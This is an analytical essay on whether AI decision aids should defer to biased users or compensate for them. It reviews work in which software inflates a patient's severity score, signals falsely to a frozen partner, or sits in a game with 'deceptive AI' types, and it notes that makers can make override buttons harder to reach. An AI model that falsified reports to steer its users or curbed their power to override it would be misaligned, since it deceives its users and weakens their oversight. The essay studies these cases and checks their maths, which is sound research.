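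One argument for deference is that the hospital put the doctor in charge of admissions, so the decision is hers. But the hospital gave her this authority for the patients' sake, so authority alone is a weak reason to let her send a sick man home.

The doctor may also have information that the software lacks. The score might reflect the patient's temperature and blood pressure but not that his daughter is a nurse who will sit with him all night. If the doctor sends him home with a score of 6, she may be right, but in the software's records her decision looks the same as a misreading.

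Even a doctor who consistently lowers the software's severity scores may be right to do so. Suppose the average patient's severity is 4 and half of the variation in the scores is noise. A patient who scores 8 probably has a true severity of about 6, because chance is likely to have pushed his score up. The doctor is right to take two points off his score unless the software already adjusts for this, but she would be wrong to take two points off a 4.

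*Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) draws on psychological research in which simple rules of thumb, using only the most relevant information, outperformed more complex methods under high uncertainty. A complex method can fit the noise in past cases so closely that it predicts new ones badly. Fabi and Hagendorff want engineers to build some human biases into machines, so they offer no evidence about any particular doctor's habits. They also accept that biases can lead to poor decisions, for example when people lack the relevant expertise. A hospital can check a doctor's habit against her patients' outcomes, but that check is less useful when the apparent error expresses a value.

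### One record, two doctors

Suppose a different doctor decides whether to give patients a drug with unpleasant side effects. The software reports a severity score *s* for each patient, and she perceives a share *d* of that severity. She treats a patient when *d* × *s* exceeds *c*, the perceived severity at which the drug's benefits start to outweigh its side effects for her. The software's records show that she treats only patients who score above 6.

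Those records fit a cautious doctor who reads the scores correctly and gives the side effects a lot of weight (*d* = 1, *c* = 6). They are equally consistent with a doctor who perceives half the severity and would treat anyone above 3 if she saw it accurately (*d* = 0.5, *c* = 3). Any other pair in which *c* is six times *d* would produce the same records.

Now a patient arrives with a severity of 4. The software can report 4, or report 8, doubling the score to compensate for suspected misreading.

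| | Cautious doctor | Misreading doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports 4 | Perceives 4, does not treat | Perceives 2, does not treat |
| Software reports 8 | Perceives 8, treats | Perceives 4, treats |
| Her decision if she saw the true severity | Not to treat | To treat |

Doubling the score leads the misreading doctor to the decision she would have made if she had read the score correctly, but it misleads the cautious doctor into giving a drug that she thinks will do this patient more harm than good. The software observes the same behaviour from both doctors, who treat at every reported score above 6 and at none below it.

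Observing how she prescribes other drugs may not help. Suppose the hospital introduces a drug with half the side effects, and each doctor halves her threshold to match. The cautious doctor now treats when *s* is greater than 3. The misreading doctor treats when half of *s* is greater than 1.5, which is also when *s* is greater than 3, so their records are still identical.

### Why more observation does not settle it

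Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out what someone wants from what she does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the doctor's case is an instance of a general problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

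Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants, so every reward function fits. They assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

A system that doesn't know the human's reward function can do badly by it. Regret is the gap between the best result available and the result achieved. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever such a system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

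Some of the simplest accounts of the doctor are absurd, so we can't just choose the simplest one, as a scientist with too many theories normally would. In one, she has no goals and acts purely from habit. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does, and so never makes a mistake. In a third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time. Each of these requires little more than a description of her behaviour, while a sensible account must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. The sensible account is also about as simple as its mirror image, in which she wants her patients to get worse and is correspondingly bad at achieving it.

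This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. That length depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They present the claim that sensible accounts are more complex as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

People nevertheless judge one another's biases every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, that they could not have learned from observation alone. A developer can build in such assumptions, for example that doctors want their patients to recover. This assumption rules out the absurd accounts, but it doesn't distinguish the cautious doctor from the misreading one,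 because both want their patients to recover.

### Breaking the tie

A developer who wants to know which doctor is using the software needs a different kind of information, such as how she acts when she cannot misread the severity. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win the money, or she may believe that Bob has the better cards and want to flatter him by losing. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help to distinguish these explanations. Similarly, if a laboratory test shows the doctor how severe a patient's condition is, the misreading doctor will treat above 3 and the cautious doctor only above 6.

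This method is unobtrusive because the software only watches the doctor, but it assumes that she reads the test correctly and cares about side effects as much as she does in other cases. If she is simply more willing to treat an illness that a laboratory has confirmed, the software will mistake this value for a misreading.

The developer could also show the doctor a patient with a score of 4 and ask her how severe his condition is. She will say 4 if she is cautious and 2 if she is misreading the severity. Asking her what severity would justify the drug gives a second check. But her answers may not be reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and other research in which people were partly unaware of their own biases.

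Her patients' outcomes are harder to distort. The software could show her the patients at 4, 5 and 6 whom she left untreated, what happened to them, and what usually happens to similar patients who take the drug. The misreading doctor will be surprised at how ill they were, while the cautious doctor won't be and may point out that they avoided weeks of nausea. Outcomes can show whether a doctor predicted the illness correctly, but not how much nausea is worth avoiding.

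Finally, the developer can see whether she changes her mind on reflection. If she lowers her threshold after thinking over the list, that is some evidence that her old one was a mistake. It is not conclusive, because a persuasive argument can move someone away from a value as well as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of choices between gambles, in which some participants reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

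Three of these four methods are open, in that the doctor learns of the suspected misreading or at least sees the evidence. A developer who gathers enough evidence to justify hidden compensation will therefore usually have gone a long way towards correcting her openly. If she has been misreading scores, she may stop once she has seen the list. Compensation remains useful only if she agrees that she misreads scores but keeps doing it.

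### Whether there is a true preference to find

All of these methods assume that the doctor has a settled view of side effects. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that often no such view exists. They criticize an approach in economics that they call preference purification. When someone chooses inconsistently, the economist treats the inconsistency as a mistake, works out what the person would have chosen without it, and uses that to measure the person's welfare.

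In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and then considered selling it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, since every student faced the same choice of leaving with a mug or with money. But the experiment does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

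Purifying a person's preferences of bias would require a correct answer beneath their psychology, as if each person contained a perfectly rational agent whose wishes psychology distorts. Infante and colleagues test this idea with Joe, who buys cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would taste and how it would affect his health. If these facts don't determine whether taste or health matters more, he breaks no rule of reasoning by choosing whichever food is displayed prominently.

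The doctor could be like Joe. After one of her patients suffers badly from the drug, she raises her threshold to 7, and after an untreated patient deteriorates, she lowers it to 5. Software that treats 5 as her real threshold would be favoring her reaction to one case over her reaction to the other. It might reasonably use 6 to predict her decisions, but calling 6 her true preference would go beyond the data. Infante and colleagues similarly argue that economists could adjust inconsistent choices to fit a model without claiming to have discovered what people really want.

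The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can infer a person's real preferences from ordinary facts about them, without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he would prefer fruit if he were thinking clearly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that regret also depends on circumstances. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought only enough money for fruit. Asking Joe which preference is really his does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is asked.

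*The econ within or the econ above* offers a different defence, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. On this view, purifying her preferences means asking what she would prefer if her attitudes were coherent. Suppose the doctor says that every patient above 3 should have the drug, believes that this patient is at 4, and does not intend to treat him. An observer can identify the conflict between these attitudes without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

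This answers the psychological objection, but there can still be more than one way to restore coherence. She could treat the patient or decide that 3 was too low. If both changes are equally small, coherence is no reason to prefer either, and software that picks treatment is adding a value that did not come from her.

The critique also has a limit, which Infante and colleagues accept. Some energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. This can reasonably be called a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price and people can be assumed to want to pay less. The emergency doctor who reads a 6 as a 4 can be called mistaken for the same reason, since her patients' actual condition provides an objective ranking. The critique therefore does not weaken the case for helping her, and counts mainly against compensating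 the cautious doctor.

### Learning the user's goal

If the software compensates because its goal differs from the doctor's, a natural remedy is to have it adopt her goal. Developers already do something like this when they personalise a system. Swaminathan and Danks describe two ways to serve users with different values. A developer can merge those values into a single standard for everyone, or give each user a system that adapts to her. Personalisation seems to avoid the conflict, but the developer may have too little data about each user, and two users may get different outputs for the same input. It also assumes that each user has stable and precise values, which Joe lacks.

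In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, which only she knows. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want her to have it, rather than want coffee for itself. Because they share a reward, she has a reason to teach the robot her preferences, and it has a reason to learn them.

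In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes she is only doing what is best for herself would conclude that she prefers paperclips, without knowing by how much. If it started with no idea of her preference, its average estimate of a paperclip's value would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00. But a robot that takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50.

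Making one of each would look like a small error to an observer who did not know that she was teaching. A system that compensated for it would be correcting a choice she had made to convey information. This is another reason to defer, at least to users who know that the system is learning from them.

The original game assumes that the human plays well. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games that also lets researchers relax the assumption that she is rational. In their larger problems, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching. But even when the robot allows for irrationality, it still has to work out which of her actions are irrational, so the problem of the two doctors remains. If the software assumes that the misreading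 doctor acts rationally, it will conclude that she wants to treat only above 6 and adopt her error as its goal instead of helping her.

Swaminathan and Danks doubt that having a system learn the user's goal would stop it from compensating. A system's inferences about a user's values are almost always partial and noisy, so the goal it learns will probably resemble the user's without matching it. Suppose the software infers that the cautious doctor's real threshold is 5. When a patient scores 6 and she is about to leave him untreated, it reports 7 so that she treats him. This is meant to serve her goal, but it misleads her into a decision she would reject if she knew the true score.

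They conclude that learning can reduce compensation but is unlikely to eliminate it. That seems right, though the amount of compensation depends on the size of the error. If the software had put her threshold at 6.4, no whole-number score would lie between its estimate and her actual threshold, so it would have no reason to adjust anything. Calling the problem noise may understate it, because more data normally reduces noise, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even when the data are complete.

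### Where deference fails

Deference has its own drawbacks. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot orders that it may follow or ignore. Both want the same result, but only the human knows exactly what that is, and the robot must infer it from her orders. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she sometimes errs, the robot can learn what she wants from her past orders and do better than she would.

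In their experiments, the human is noisily rational, meaning that she is more likely to choose better options but sometimes picks a worse one. At the level of noise they use, someone choosing between options worth 6 and 4 would take the better one about 73% of the time, while a robot that had learned her preferences would always take it. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually improve on her choices, but the longer it takes to learn from her.

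These errors are random, but the misreading doctor's are not. A robot that expected random errors would see her leave every patient at 4, 5 and 6 untreated and conclude that she meant to. The theorem guarantees an advantage for a robot with a correct model of how the human errs, but the robot cannot learn that model from her behaviour.

The robot can also do worse than an obedient one. Milli and colleagues tested robots that left out some of the features the human cared about, as the emergency software leaves out the patient's daughter. These robots disobeyed too often, and some would have achieved more by following every order. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features did better than obedient ones and still obeyed more than they would with an accurate list. A developer who is unsure which features matter to a doctor should therefore include too many rather than too few.

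Milli and colleagues also propose a test. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In the experiments, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

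Armstrong and Mindermann see a danger in this result, because a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They define overriding someone as putting her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by her own standards. Reporting 8 for the patient at 4 overrides the cautious doctor but helps the misreading one. Under the same definition, reporting an honest 4 overrides the misreading doctor, because it leads her to leave the patient untreated. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination, which many people would say the honest report protects.

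Milli and colleagues also assume that the human and the robot share a reward, so other people matter only as far as the human cares about them. This assumption is safe when someone is ordering coffee, but it fails when a clinician knowingly gives some patients worse care because of their race. A system that deferred to her would let her do so, and one that had learned her goal perfectly would help her. Swaminathan and Danks hold that even a personalised system should not advance such values.

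In her case it is possible to tell bias from value, and the answer counts against deferring to her. Someone still has to decide when a user's goal is bad enough to set aside. That is a moral judgement about the two goals, and it cannot be settled from a record of her decisions. But the hospital could reject her goal without deceiving her, by openly taking these decisions away from her.

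## Why learning systems come to compensate

So far, the hospital's developers have decided how their software responds to a biased doctor. But in *Bias Mitigation via Compensation*, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) argue that a system that learns from results will come to compensate for its partner's bias, and they support the claim with a short proof, a worked example and a simulation. If they are right, a developer can't prevent compensation simply by not building it in.

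### A theorem about imperfect partners

The proof concerns a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that repeatedly acts and receives rewards. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

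Swaminathan and Danks split the state into two parts, one for the environment and one for what the other agents are doing. They compare a partner who behaves optimally with one who doesn't. The action that yields the highest reward with the optimal partner, *a*, yields less with the suboptimal one. They prove (Theorem 1) that if another action now yields more than *a*, the optimal policy has changed, because a policy that keeps choosing *a* gets less reward than one that switches to the better action.

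The theorem is true, but it applies only when the partner's mistakes change the AI's best action, and some harmful mistakes don't. A doctor who takes ten minutes too long over every decision harms her patients, but no change to the score would make her faster. Even the doctor who subtracts two from every score makes the wrong decision only for patients at 5 and 6. If the reward depends only on her admission decisions, adjusting the other patients' scores would not increase it.

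A more serious limit is that the theorem takes the partner's behaviour as given before the system acts. This is true of the driver who reacts half a second late. He will brake late whatever the car does, so the car brakes early. It isn't true of the emergency doctor, because the system reports an 8 to change what she does next. As written, the theorem covers compensation through actions but not through adjusted reports, the kind Swaminathan and Danks most need to defend. It also assumes that the system's last action has no effect on the next case, so it doesn't cover a doctor who changes her habits in response to the scores.

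The timing problem is easy to fix by putting the doctor's rule for reading scores in the reward function instead of the state. The reward for a report is then the reward for whatever she does on seeing it. A patient at 6 is admitted on an honest report if she takes scores at face value, but needs a report of 7 or higher if she subtracts two. The same proof then shows that honest reporting is no longer optimal, provided the software can send a 7 and the reward doesn't penalize it for doing so. The developer controls both conditions, as the worked example shows.

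### Three messages and a reward

In that example, the software predicts that a doctor will prescribe too weak a treatment. It can understate the patient's condition, not intervene, or exaggerate the symptoms. It earns 2 points if the patient gets proper treatment and loses 1 otherwise. Only exaggerating the symptoms leads to proper treatment.

The software picks its message at random. It exaggerates with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training adjusts. This probability is one half when θ is 0 and approaches 1 as θ grows. The other two messages share the remaining probability equally. The training method, policy gradient, repeatedly moves θ in the direction that increases the expected reward, with bigger steps where the reward rises more steeply.

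The expected reward is 2σ(θ) − (1 − σ(θ)), or 3σ(θ) − 1. Its slope is therefore 3σ′(θ), where σ′(θ) = σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). Swaminathan and Danks print 3σ(θ), leaving out the derivative. Both expressions are positive, so the error affects the speed of learning but not its direction. Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 1, the correct slope is 0.75, so θ moves to 0.75 and the probability of exaggerating rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The next two steps raise the probability to 0.80 and 0.87. With the printed formula, it would reach 0.82 after one step and 0.98 after two.

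The paper is inconsistent about the reward for leaving the doctor alone. The software earns 0 in the text but loses a point in the calculation. Swaminathan's thesis uses 0 in the calculation, but the sentence introducing it still describes a one-point deduction. She explains that she made the reward larger than the penalty so that the algorithm would keep trying rather than settle on non-interference.

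That choice would matter a great deal if exaggeration sometimes failed. If exaggeration works with probability *p*, it earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing whenever *p* is above one third. Software trained this way would misreport a patient's condition even when misreporting was more likely to fail than succeed. If the penalty were 4 points instead of 1, exaggeration would be worthwhile only if it worked more than two thirds of the time.

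### Pricing a false report

The software's only honest option in the example is to leave the doctor alone, which always fails. Swaminathan and Danks don't consider what happens if the developer adds a better honest option. Suppose the software can also openly warn the doctor, which leads to proper treatment with probability *q*, and receives a penalty *c* for every false report. The reward for exaggerating is then 2 − *c*, and the expected reward for warning the doctor is 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1. Warning has the higher expected reward whenever *q* is greater than 1 − *c*/3.

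| Cost of a false report | The warning earns more if it works |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 0.6 | More than 80% of the time |
| 1.5 | More than 50% of the time |
| 2.4 | More than 20% of the time |

If the penalty for a false report, *c*, is zero, even a warning that works 99 times in 100 yields less reward than exaggeration, which works every time. A warning that works 85% of the time yields more once *c* is 0.6, less than a third of the reward for a properly treated patient. The software learns to exaggerate because the developer gave it no useful honest message and no penalty for false reports. Leaving *c* out of the reward is also a choice, since it sets the penalty at zero.

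Developers already penalize AI systems for what they say. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models how AI can assist people with biased beliefs. In that model, the AI's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for intervening, and there is no penalty for staying quiet. A true warning could incur this penalty as easily as a false score. To discourage falsehood, the developer has to measure it. This is easy with the hospital's software, which calculates an honest score before it displays anything, so the penalty can depend on the difference between the calculated score and the displayed one. It is harder with a system that learns to produce messages directly, because there is no separate estimate to compare them with.

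A high penalty also has drawbacks. If the doctor heeds only 30% of warnings and the developer makes *c* large enough to rule out exaggeration, 70% of these patients will get too weak a treatment. Some developers would accept that and others wouldn't. Either way, their choice of *c* would be a moral decision about honesty and patient care, carried out by the learning algorithm.

### A partner that stops learning

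The simulation is meant to show that compensation extends beyond a neat example. Two programs, A and B, play a number game for a shared reward. In each case A has a number, its state, and sends B a signal, which may or may not be that number. B sees only the signal and answers with a number. Both gain a point if A's state and B's answer add up to 10, and lose a point otherwise. They use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice in each situation and increasingly picks the choice with the highest estimate.

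Each run lasts 5,000 cases. In the control condition, both programs learn throughout. In the other condition, B stops learning after the first 20% of cases, which is how Swaminathan and Danks represent anchoring bias. The pair succeeded 97.18% of the time in the control condition and 77.66% of the time when B stopped learning. But the two conditions did not differ significantly in the last 1,000 cases, so A had apparently learned to work with B's fixed behavior. Swaminathan and Danks report that A learned to send its true state to the unbiased B but sometimes sent a different number to the biased one, and they conclude that A compensates for B's bias by "deceiving" it.

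This recovery involved about 976 extra failures in each run, a gap of 19.52 percentage points over 5,000 cases. If these were admission decisions, no hospital would let its software learn on real patients. A hospital would instead train the software on old records or simulated doctors, inspect what it had learned and then decide whether to use it. The developer could therefore notice the adjusted scores and reject them, even if the software had learned to make the adjustments by itself.

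The published statistics also seem inconsistent with the 10,000 runs that Swaminathan and Danks report. The F statistic grows with the number of runs, and their value of 60.06, combined with a standardised difference of 3.44, implies only about ten runs in each condition, assuming equal groups. The difference in success is large enough to be convincing even with ten runs, so this casts doubt on the reporting more than on the result.

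B is also a crude model of anchoring. A person who anchors on a first figure usually adjusts away from it, but not far enough. B doesn't adjust at all after case 1,000 and keeps whatever mistakes it had made by then. This design rules out correction, because nothing A sends can teach B anything. The simulation can show that A adapts to a partner who cannot learn, but not that adapting works better than teaching.

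It is also doubtful that A deceives B. Suppose A's state is 7, so B needs to answer 3, and B froze with the habit of answering 3 to a signal of 4. A should then send 4, which has become the pair's code for 7 within the game. Swaminathan's thesis defines deception as systematically causing others to form false beliefs in order to make the whole human-AI system more likely to succeed. It is hard to say what false belief B forms here, since it has only a table of which answers have worked. The emergency doctor's case is different because a severity score of 8 already means something to her, to the nurses and to anyone else who reads the record.

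The rules of the game do not favour reporting the true number, since any code that gives each state its own signal would earn the full reward. It is therefore puzzling that A's signal usually matched its state in the control condition, where B was unbiased. The thesis reports that they matched in 87.79% of cases there and in 79.64% when B froze.

These percentages don't fit the reported test result either. The odds of a match were about 7.2 to 1 in the control condition and 3.9 to 1 in the frozen condition, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. The thesis and the paper both report an odds ratio of infinity, which would require the control condition to have no mismatches or the frozen condition to have no matches. A gap of eight percentage points is some evidence that A changed its signals, but it is not the "stark contrast" that Swaminathan and Danks describe.

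### Acting around an error

Other researchers have built systems that adapt to a biased person without telling her anything false. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies a helper AI and a human who want the same thing but disagree about how the world works. The AI has the correct model. It commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds in the way that looks best under her own model. The motivating example is a driver who gives too much weight to rare dangers and takes the wheel from a self-driving car when she shouldn't.

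Suppose a car can safely travel at 110 kilometres an hour, but the driver takes over whenever it goes above 100, and then drives at 80. If the car's AI assumes that she judges the road correctly, the car sets off at 110 and ends up at 80, but if the AI allows for her fear, the car travels at 100. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that, in general, the ideal joint result is at least as good as the best the AI can achieve when it knows the human's model, which is at least as good as what it achieves by assuming that the human shares its own. The second comparison holds because an AI that knows the human's model can still choose the policy it would have chosen under that assumption, if that policy is best.

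They also give an upper limit on how much the naive policy can lose. The limit grows with the difference between the two models, but it is often too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it exceeds the largest possible total reward once the predicted probabilities differ by more than 0.05 in total. In simulations of a driving problem and a game about gathering food and maintaining a shelter, knowing the human's model led to large gains.

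The important difference from the reported 8 is that the human knows the AI's whole policy in advance. The car could announce that it will stay at 100 because she is nervous above that speed, and it would still compensate for her mistaken view.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that the AI already knows how the human is mistaken. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) have the AI learn this from the human's behaviour. They use "centaur" to mean a human and an AI acting as one decision-maker. The AI proposes each action, and the human either allows it or overrides it, which takes some effort. She can always override, so the AI never removes any of her options.

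In their main example, a person asks a self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. She prefers the vegan meal when she sets out but the doughnut when she gets close to the shop. Dividing the value of each meal by one plus the number of steps until she eats it can produce this reversal. Suppose the vegan meal has a value of 10 and the doughnut 5. When they are 14 and 11 steps away, they are worth 0.67 and 0.42 to her, so she heads for the restaurant. Ten steps later they are worth 2 and 2.5, so she stops for the doughnut.

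The car can avoid this by taking a detour that is two steps longer. In simulations, a person with strongly shifting preferences overrode every proposal she disagreed with if the penalty for overriding was 0.2 or less, so the car couldn't help her. If the penalty was between 0.21 and 0.4, she refused the direct route but accepted the detour. Above 0.4, she let the car drive straight past the shop. The car started without information about her penalty or preferences. It tried the direct route in the first episodes, learned from her overrides and switched to the detour.

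These results show that the AI's influence partly depends on how hard it is to override. A company could increase that influence by making the override button harder to reach, while formally leaving every option open. But overriding also lets the human correct the AI. When Çelikok and colleagues gave the human the right model of the food-and-shelter game and the AI the wrong one, the AI learned from her overrides to play about as well as she did. The emergency doctor can't correct the hospital software in this way, because she sees only the adjusted score.

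Compensating for a human's error becomes harder when the AI and the human disagree about the situation as well as the best action. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects good rocks and avoids bad ones, using a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. The AI knows that the sensor still works well from far away, but the human believes that it doesn't. If the rover measures a distant rock and finds it good, the AI is confident in the result but the human hardly changes her mind, and she may refuse to let the rover collect it. If she does, the AI can't help without changing her beliefs. Repeated measurements would eventually persuade her, but they could take longer than driving to every rock, in which case persuading her isn't worthwhile.

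An AI system can also prepare for biased partners before it meets any real ones. Researchers often study this in Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and have to coordinate. Agents that train with copies of themselves tend to cooperate badly with people, who play differently. According to *human ai collaboration*, a blog post by researchers who tested this in the game, the problem is worse in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Training with copies should move a competitive agent towards a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, but a cooperative agent has no such guarantee when its partner does something unexpected.

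In *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), Bansal, Xu and colleagues trained an agent to respond as well as possible to a pool of simulated partners with human biases. A co-author's project page, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists anchoring, confirmation bias and loss aversion as examples. The agent did better in Overcooked than agents whose training partners had no such biases. Yu, Gao and colleagues had already taken a similar approach in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), which avoids the expense of collecting human data.

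An agent trained in this way might pick up a plate because its partner tends to forget them, and the partner can see it do so. But the agent learns to suit its simulated partners, including any quirks that real people lack. If the developer gets the biases wrong, the agent may compensate for mistakes that real people don't make.

### Advice for someone who follows it only sometimes

Advice is closer to the emergency doctor's case, because it works by changing what a person does. In *When not to help* (2025), the advice is always correct, and the AI chooses only whether to give it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that suggests actions while working out the user's goals and biases. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing inventory, this assistant did better than one that ignored the biases.

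*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) considers a user who sometimes follows a recommendation and sometimes falls back on her usual practice. Such users are common in workplaces. The paper cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.77%.

One example, put in medical terms, shows why the best plan can be bad advice. A doctor can start a patient on an old treatment or a new one that the doctor isn't used to. Each period counts half as much as the one before. The old treatment eventually brings a benefit of 1 per period, which is worth 0.5 when discounted to the start. The new one brings the same benefit plus a small early gain, for a total of 0.55, but only if the doctor follows it up correctly. If she follows it up in her usual way, it does lasting harm and is worth −0.45.

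Suppose the software recommends the new treatment and the correct follow-up, and the doctor follows each recommendation 80% of the time. In 20% of cases she never starts the new treatment and gets 0.5. In 64% she does everything right and gets 0.55. In the other 16% she starts the new treatment but follows it up wrongly. The average is 0.38, below the 0.5 she would get without advice. If she follows each recommendation with probability *h*, the average is 0.5 + *h*(*h* − 0.95), so recommending the new treatment helps only if she follows more than 95% of the advice. Otherwise the software should recommend the old one.

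The loss can be much larger than in this example. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any level of adherence strictly between 0 and 100%, ignoring it can leave the user arbitrarily worse off than her usual practice. But more adherence isn't always better. In a variant of the example where neither the software's plan nor the doctor's practice is ideal, a mixture of the two can beat both. They also describe warehouse workers at Alibaba who fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software didn't account for items that fold.

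The software would not recommend the old treatment to a doctor who followed its advice perfectly, but recommending it to this doctor needn't be dishonest. A recommendation is a proposal about what to do, and the software can truthfully tell her that the old treatment is the better choice given how she usually handles the follow-up. It would mislead her if it claimed that the old treatment was better in itself. A severity score is a claim about the patient, so no comparable explanation would make the reported 8 true.

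Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat the doctor's usual practice and her willingness to follow advice as outside the software's control. But in this example, the new treatment fails only because she handles the follow-up badly, which training might fix. If the software keeps recommending the old treatment, it avoids the harm but gives her no practice with the new one.

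## When the human adapts in return

Software that recommends the old treatment treats the doctor's habits as fixed. But a doctor who uses the software for years also learns about it. She may notice that patients scored at 8 look more like 6s and start to discount the scores, or she may find that she operates less often than she wants to and push harder for surgery. Once both adapt, the software's best response to a fixed habit may stop working.

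### An honest AI, a deceptive AI and a wary user

A signaling game models communication between a sender who knows something and a receiver who doesn't. The sender has a type, which the receiver cannot see, and picks a message. The receiver sees the message and acts, and the payoffs can depend on the type, the message and the action. In equilibrium, the receiver's beliefs about the sender must fit how often each type sends each message.

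Swaminathan and Danks use a game of this kind to argue that compensation can be the optimal strategy outside reinforcement learning too. The sender is an AI system, honest with probability 0.6 and otherwise deceptive, which gives its user either raw data or a recommendation. The user follows what she receives or ignores it. Swaminathan explains that a deceptive AI might send raw data to build trust, and might base its recommendations on selected information. These are the payoffs, with the AI's first and the user's second:

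| | User follows | User ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Honest AI sends raw data | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0 |
| Honest AI recommends | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Deceptive AI sends raw data | 1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Deceptive AI recommends | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6 |

Swaminathan and Danks look for an equilibrium in which the honest AI and the deceptive AI each sometimes send raw data and sometimes send a recommendation. An AI will alternate like this only if both messages earn it the same amount. Let *x* be the probability that the user follows raw data and *y* the probability that she follows a recommendation. The honest AI earns 0.5 + 1.5*x* from sending raw data and 0.7 − 0.1*y* from recommending. The deceptive AI earns 0.2 + 0.8*x* and 0.7 − 0.3*y*. Setting the two amounts equal for each AI gives the published solution, *x* = 1/37 and *y* = 59/37, but this is impossible because *y* is a probability and can't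 exceed 1.

Better arithmetic cannot save this equilibrium. For any possible *y*, the honest AI is indifferent between its messages only if the user follows raw data between 7% and 13% of the time. The deceptive AI is indifferent only if she follows it between 25% and 62.5% of the time. No user can satisfy both. (There is also a small slip further on, where the equations give the honest AI a 1 in 117 chance of sending raw data and the published figure is 1 in 118.)

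The same payoffs do have a simple equilibrium, in which both types send raw data and the user follows it. She learns nothing about the AI's type from the message, so she still thinks the AI is honest with probability 0.6. Following earns her 1.32 on average, and ignoring earns her 0.16. The honest AI gets 2 and the deceptive AI gets 1, while neither could get more than 0.7 by recommending, so nobody gains by changing. The equilibrium would still hold if only one AI in 20 were honest, because following raw data is better for the user than ignoring it as long as the chance of honesty is above 1 in 21.

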